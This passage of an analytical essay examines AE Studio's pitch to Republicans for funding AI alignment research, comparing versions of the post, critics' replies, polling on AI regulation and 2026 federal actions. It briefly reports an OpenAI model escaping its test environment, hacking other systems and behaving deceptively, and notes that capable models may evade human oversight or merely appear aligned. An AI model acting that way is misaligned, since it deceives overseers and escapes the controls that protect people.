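|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | Renewable energy, once an expensive luxury | The F-16, a light fighter that military leaders first dismissed |
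| Example of falling costs | Solar power, from $100 a watt in the 1970s to under $0.30 | Precision guidance, from million-dollar prototypes to affordable parts |
| Model for incentives | Guaranteed prices for solar power | Defence procurement incentives for cybersecurity |
| RLHF in the main text | A "clearly imperfect" alignment technique | An alignment technique |
| Conservatives | "them" | "us conservatives" |
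| Footnotes | Five | Two |

Three footnotes in the LessWrong version have no counterpart on the company's site. One, attached to the energy comparison, is about Georgetown, a traditionally conservative Texas city that switched to renewable energy to save money. In another, the authors qualify their agreement that halting AI would be like ordering the tides to stop, adding that a global pause may eventually become "entirely plausible". In the third, they concede that methods like those on their list are "highly unlikely to be sufficient for aligning superintelligent systems", meaning AI far more capable than people. They add that greater capabilities can give models more ways to get round human oversight.

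In the site version, Rosenblatt still writes that advanced AI poses real risks, that RLHF has "serious shortcomings" and that nobody expects every technique to have a negative tax. But the site version omits the footnote about superintelligence, in which AE Studio accepts the critic's central point that research which improves today's products may not be the research that prevents a catastrophe.

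The two comparisons also imply different costs. The F-16's light design made it a better fighter, so the supposed constraint was an advantage from the start. Solar power became cheap only after decades of investment and public support. If alignment resembles solar power, somebody has to pay the alignment tax for a long time before it disappears, so the solar comparison is the better argument for public funding.

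### Paying for the research

The authors ask for a research effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. They also cite Bell Labs, the telephone company laboratory that invented the transistor, and prefer light regulation. In the 2025 essay, AE Studio added smaller proposals. Government could offer computing credits, grants or preferential contracts to firms that adopt the best alignment methods, without penalising those that don't. Developers could set AI agents to work on alignment, which the company thought worthwhile even if only about 1% of the agents' output was remotely useful. Computing centres on federal land could reserve some capacity for "capability-friendly" alignment research.

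The usefulness framing is a problematic argument for public funding, because companies already have a reason to pay for techniques that improve their products, as they did with RLHF. Government funding is most needed for research that makes AI safer without making it more profitable, which a "capability-friendly" rule might exclude. AE Studio has a partial answer, since companies often underfund risky research whose benefits their competitors would share. It compares its proposals to the long-shot projects funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. This justifies funding uncertain ideas, but not favouring the ones that promise better performance.

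The money might also advance capabilities even if no hawk runs the programme. A commenter on the 2025 essay worried that companies could collect subsidies by presenting capabilities work as safety work, and asked whether the government could tell the difference. AE Studio had warned in September about "safetywashing", or passing off capability gains as safety progress. Its framing makes this harder to detect, because an official who has learned that good alignment research improves performance will not see a performance gain as a warning sign. A funder could ask applicants to show that their method makes a model safer at the same level of capability, though a model that only looked aligned might also pass that test.

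The authors added, in the footnote disclosing their own interest, that conservatives responded surprisingly well to neglected approaches, especially when these were discussed alongside negative alignment taxes and economic competitiveness. The usefulness framing therefore helped them promote their own kind of research as well as alignment in general. The proposed contracting preference could also benefit AE Studio, which is now seeking defence work.

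## Framings the authors advised against

*Making a conservative case for alignment* advises against presenting alignment as a reason to slow progress, as restrictive regulation, as opposition to open-source models, or as part of a campaign about bias and social justice. AI safety advocates often make these arguments, but phgubbins and the AE Studio co-authors had to drop them to promise Republicans that alignment supports innovation. They separately advise readers on how to behave in front of lawmakers, since an advocate can put people off even with a good argument.

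### What to leave out

The authors object to slowing down and to regulation because they believe America should solve alignment by funding research rather than restricting developers. They want "lightweight governance" and describe attempts to "regulate away innovation" as less serious than their own approach. They do not say which rules they would accept.

Anyone can download and modify an open-source model. Some safety advocates oppose releasing powerful ones because the developer can't take them back. The authors suspect that this is a false choice, since researchers have made many advances in alignment by experimenting on open models. In a footnote, they quote another writer's view that such releases are extremely unlikely to do net harm until open models push the frontier of what AI can do. This position is sensible, but a lawmaker who hears only that alignment doesn't require "avoiding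 open sourcing" won't know that it applies only until open models reach that point.

The authors object to mixing bias into alignment partly for practical reasons. What they call an "Everything-Bagel" policy loads one goal with many others. If Congress funded alignment research but required grant holders to meet diversity targets, hire locally and cut their emissions, each condition might be worthwhile but would add cost, delay and opponents. The authors cite the policy analyst Dean Ball in arguing that Republicans are less prone to this than the left and may therefore be better at tackling a focused technical problem. They also fear that including bias would invite the label "woke AI".

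The AE Studio pitch itself ties alignment to other goals, such as beating China, industrial leadership and funding for unusual research like the company's. The authors seem to object to adding progressive causes more than to adding causes in general.

### How to behave with lawmakers

The authors advise against pretending to be conservative, and against pushing for policy commitments before listeners have absorbed what the technology might do. They also imply that nobody should talk down to Republicans, whom they found "quite capable of grasping complex technical concepts".

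The centrist commenter who had been voting for conservatives agreed, explaining that people distrust most of what a political opponent tells them because they find it hard to tell when he is trying to trick them. If an advocate allows only one solution and listeners are sure it is wrong, they will also reject the argument that led to it, which the commenter considered perfectly good logic. An advocate does better to establish the facts and leave the remedy open.

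The authors want "more genuine conservatives" to explain AI alignment, "not just people who are kinda pretending to be". Hardly any of the post's readers are conservative, so most cannot follow this advice themselves. A progressive researcher would have to brief a conservative and leave the explaining to them.

### The promise of no slowdown

The authors write that a conservative approach to alignment "doesn't require slowing progress", and they base this claim on the disputed idea of a negative alignment tax. Even if that idea is right, it shows only that alignment research need not slow AI down.

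The critic who attacked the negative tax thought it "near-certainly false" that a country could pursue innovation efficiently, do some alignment research along the way, and very probably learn enough to prevent a catastrophe in time. The critic asked the authors for any version of that claim that they would give more than a 5% chance of being true.

The critic wanted policymakers to hear some "hard truths", and considered it highly likely that AI development must slow and that governments will need serious regulation, though the critic was happy with little regulation for systems behind the frontier. Nobody understands the risks precisely enough to draw the legal line in exactly the right place, so lawmakers will probably have to choose between rules that are too strict and rules that are dangerously lax. Researchers can usefully explore a convenient possibility whether its chance is 0.25%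 or 25%, but anyone who advises a government needs to know which.

The authors answered several other commenters but apparently not this one. AE Studio's later footnote about a global pause comes closest to a reply.

The critic has the stronger argument. Whether a slowdown is necessary depends on forecasts that nobody can check, but it was the authors who made a promise. They could have told lawmakers that alignment research is worth funding whether or not AI has to slow down, which both sides believe. An official who relied on the promise, and later learned that most alignment researchers in AE Studio's own survey favoured a pause or a dramatic slowdown, might reasonably feel misled. The authors would then lose the trust that their advice on manner is meant to build.

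### Naming an ideology

The commenter who wanted arguments without any mention of party said that an argument that works on conservatives because they are conservative will almost unavoidably put off somebody else. If it doesn't depend on their conservatism, the commenter said, it could have left politics out. The commenter recalled what happened to the discussion of masks during the covid pandemic, and compared people who try to cure polarisation by talking about ideology to a bug in a glue trap that puts another leg in the glue to push itself free.

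The authors replied that AI safety was already politicized, because the left had spent almost a year smuggling social progressivism into it. Another commenter agreed that the field was already heavily partisan and argued that ignoring this could turn AI into a partisan fight like the one over climate change.

The dilemma is weaker than it looks, because an advocate can give different people different reasons for the same conclusion without offending anyone. But the authors gave offence when they dismissed Kamala Harris's comments on AI risk as "DEI-flavored" and blamed the left for much of the confusion, in a public post that any Democratic staffer could read.

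Since then, Americans have divided over AI companies more than over AI rules. Republicans and Democrats had similar views of the companies in 2024, but The Washington Times (2026) reported in May that Democrats' views had worsened while Republicans' had improved. The parties remain close on regulation. According to ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*, the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adults in 2026 and found that two in three thought the government had done too little to rein in AI, with roughly equal shares in each party. Some commentators would like the parties to divide on this too. Deseret News' *AI concern is bipartisan* (2026) replies to the conservative commentator Ben Shapiro, who had treated resistance to AI and data centres as proof that "the Left hates innovation".

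### What Republican voters accept

No published experiment seems to have tested the AE Studio framings on voters or members of Congress, but polls show that Republican voters mostly don't object to restricting AI.

The fairest test is probably the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). University of Maryland researchers gave 1,202 adults a briefing and the strongest arguments on each side, all reviewed by experts from both sides. Between 59% and 69% found the arguments against regulation convincing, including the claim that caution would hurt innovation, but 77% to 84% found the arguments in favour convincing. Afterwards, 84% of Republicans wanted AI that makes important decisions about people, in areas such as hiring and health care, to pass a government test before use. The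 test would check for biased decisions as well as security flaws, so the mention of bias evidently did not turn most of them against it.

Two groups that favour AI safeguards have found much the same. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) is based on a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, in which many questions offered a choice between two policies. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), which Morning Consult ran in May, covers 750 Republican voters. Vanderbilt University asked more simply about regulating AI in its poll, according to Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026).

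| Poll | What respondents supported | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios, on Vanderbilt's poll | Regulating AI | 61% | 56% |
| Program for Public Consultation | A government test before decision-making AI goes into use | 84% | 81% |
| AI Policy Institute | Mandatory safety standards, against no regulation | 77% | 82% |
| AI Policy Institute | No smarter-than-human AI until companies can show control | 83% | 84% |
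| AI Policy Institute | National security testing of the most capable models | 65% | 56% |
| AI Policy Institute | Coordinating with allies on standards | 49% | 55% |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Independent security testing, required by law | 71% | Not asked |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Trump making China accept American rules on AI | 77% | Not asked |

Some of the wording favored the sponsors. The AI Policy Institute's no-regulation option placed all responsibility for illegal activity on users, a position few people would choose, and Americans for Responsible Innovation put Trump's name in several questions. But requiring companies to prove they can control smarter-than-human AI before building it is a real restriction, and Republicans accepted it as readily as Democrats.

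Wording may matter more when a question involves other countries. Fewer than half of Republicans backed coordinating with allies, and Fox News (2026) found that six in ten wanted America to act independently on AI regulation. Yet 77% liked the idea of Trump negotiating with China and forcing it to agree. The 28-point gap fits AE Studio's belief that strength appeals to Republicans more than cooperation does, but it does not measure the effect of a framing because the polls had different samples and asked about different things.

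Balara (2025) reported a Fox News poll in which eight in ten registered voters wanted careful AI development to manage the risks, while two in ten wanted rapid advances to stay ahead of countries like China. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose speed, but most still chose caution.

Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, ran a randomised experiment as part of a survey of almost 6,200 people. The study was for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that had publicly opposed federal attempts to block state AI laws. Each respondent considered one hypothetical Democratic or Republican candidate who took one position on AI, and said whether this made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Trump voters said they were more likely to vote for Republicans who would make AI companies liable for harming children. In the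 17 states where Trump did best, they said they were less likely to vote for Republicans who would stop states from regulating AI, but this was not so in other states. Toscano and Stone give the sizes of these effects only in charts, and warn that people are unreliable about how they would vote. They tested policies, so their results cannot show whether one argument for a policy works better than another.

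Message tests are less encouraging for the preservation framing. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), researchers tested several themes on 1,063 people. Existential risk performed worst in every demographic group, while jobs and children performed best. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August in which conservatives and liberals rated messages as they heard them. In the first round, warnings from the heads of AI companies did not convince conservatives that a catastrophe was plausible. In the second, the researchers replaced those warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had recently escaped its test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. This worked much better, and many participants were horrified.

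Engagious does not name a sponsor or give group sizes, and news about the incident could have influenced participants between rounds, though most had not heard of it. The result still counters the centrist commenter's objection that nobody had seen AI do anything frightening. It also supports the authors on one point of vocabulary, since conservatives grudgingly accepted specific rules but distrusted "more regulation" as an idea. But it is evidence against them on the Everything-Bagel problem, because the most persuasive message began with jobs, data centres, children and privacy and only then moved on to catastrophe. Such a list might be the best way to get a voter's attention even if it would make a bad bill.

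### Conservatives who want restraint

Some conservatives have made exactly the arguments that the authors thought unwise. Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor, spoke at the National Conservatism conference in September 2025, which drew about 1,200 people, many of them Trump administration staff. *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (2025) gives the full text. Miller argued that superintelligence would ruin human survival, education, work, marriage and religion. He moved quickly past extinction because he had found many people "weirdly unconcerned" about it. He called superintelligence a false god and told the audience, which wanted strong borders, that it was ignoring an invasion by alien intelligences inside America's own data centres.

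Miller wanted a worldwide shutdown of superintelligence development, strict regulation, treaties and a campaign to stigmatise the developers as evil. He argued that America and China are racing towards the same disaster, so each would have good reason to stop once it recognised the danger. He ignored nearly all of AE Studio's advice on what to say but, as a conservative, met its main requirement for how to say it.

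Miller reported good questions and interest from conservative media, the same kind of evidence AE Studio offers for its own meetings. Online, one commenter objected that he had demonised much of the AI safety community and risked making liberals support AI because conservatives hated it. Miller replied that he would give liberals different reasons, such as the gap between AI trillionaires and the unemployed. His attack on "Bay Area leftist" values undermines that answer, because liberals can read the speech too.

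Republican senator Josh Hawley made a milder case at the same conference. According to his office's *Senator Hawley Warns ‘AI Threatens the Working Man’ at NatCon5* (2025), he warned that AI would put millions out of work and entrench the power of those who already had the most. He called for enforceable technical standards to protect children, and gave a religious reason for accepting human limits: people are "creatures—not gods". Toscano and Stone showed voters an unattributed passage from Hawley, and 44% agreed with it. 32% agreed with a passage in which Marc Andreessen, whom AE Studio had hoped to win over, said AI was possibly the best thing civilisation has created.

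The preservation framing can also lead to support for pausing AI development. Compact's *On AI, Bernie Is the Last Conservative* defines conservatism as a preference for familiar problems over unknown ones and quotes the eighteenth-century statesman Edmund Burke against "perilous adventures". It concludes that Bernie Sanders, a socialist senator who wants a pause, holds the conservative position on AI. AE Studio starts from much the same premise but tells Republicans that no pause is needed.

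Other conservatives disagree with all of this. Gregory Conti, a politics professor at Princeton, attacked the industry in Compact's *The AI Apocalypse Is Already Here*, citing its leaders' own predictions of a "permanent underclass". Pethokoukis (2026) strongly disagreed with him the following month in *Yes, conservatives can support advanced AI*. A pitch that reassures Pethokoukis may annoy Hawley, so an advocate needs to know which kind of conservative he is meeting.

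### Restriction under a Republican government

At first the Trump administration behaved much as AE Studio had expected. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House opposed regulation as a threat to American dominance, but also encouraged open-source models and called for research into understanding and controlling AI. On the same day Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, telling agencies to buy only truthful and ideologically neutral language models. The authors had feared that the right would reject technical safety along with "woke AI", but the White House treated them separately.

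Republicans in Congress and the states were less united. That summer, 99 senators voted down a moratorium on state AI laws (Tech Brew, 2025). In December, after a second attempt had failed, Trump ordered his advisers to propose a "minimally burdensome" national framework. The administration also told Republicans in Utah that it categorically opposed their AI safety bill, according to Politico's *Poll* (2026). Dean Ball, whom the AE Studio authors had cited in 2024, was the lead author of the Action Plan while serving in the White House. He later told Politico that Republican voters "by and large are not buying" the idea that no regulation is best.

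Then the administration itself became more restrictive. In June 2026 Trump issued an order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of another model at the government's request. In October an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described the result as a licensing system in practice (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*).

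This is hard to reconcile with the authors' bet that a Republican government would not accept a significant sacrifice for safer AI. Officials held back two of America's best models in the middle of a supposed race with China. The withdrawal was not a general slowdown, since it lasted less than three weeks and affected one company, and the government did not require anyone to align their models. But officials used a national security power and avoided the word "licensing", which suggests that the authors understood Republicans' preferred vocabulary better than their willingness to intervene.

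Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. Any new AI law will then need Democratic votes and, in practice, Trump's signature, so advocates will have to persuade both parties. The new committee chairs will be Democrats, the party the post blames for confusing the issue.
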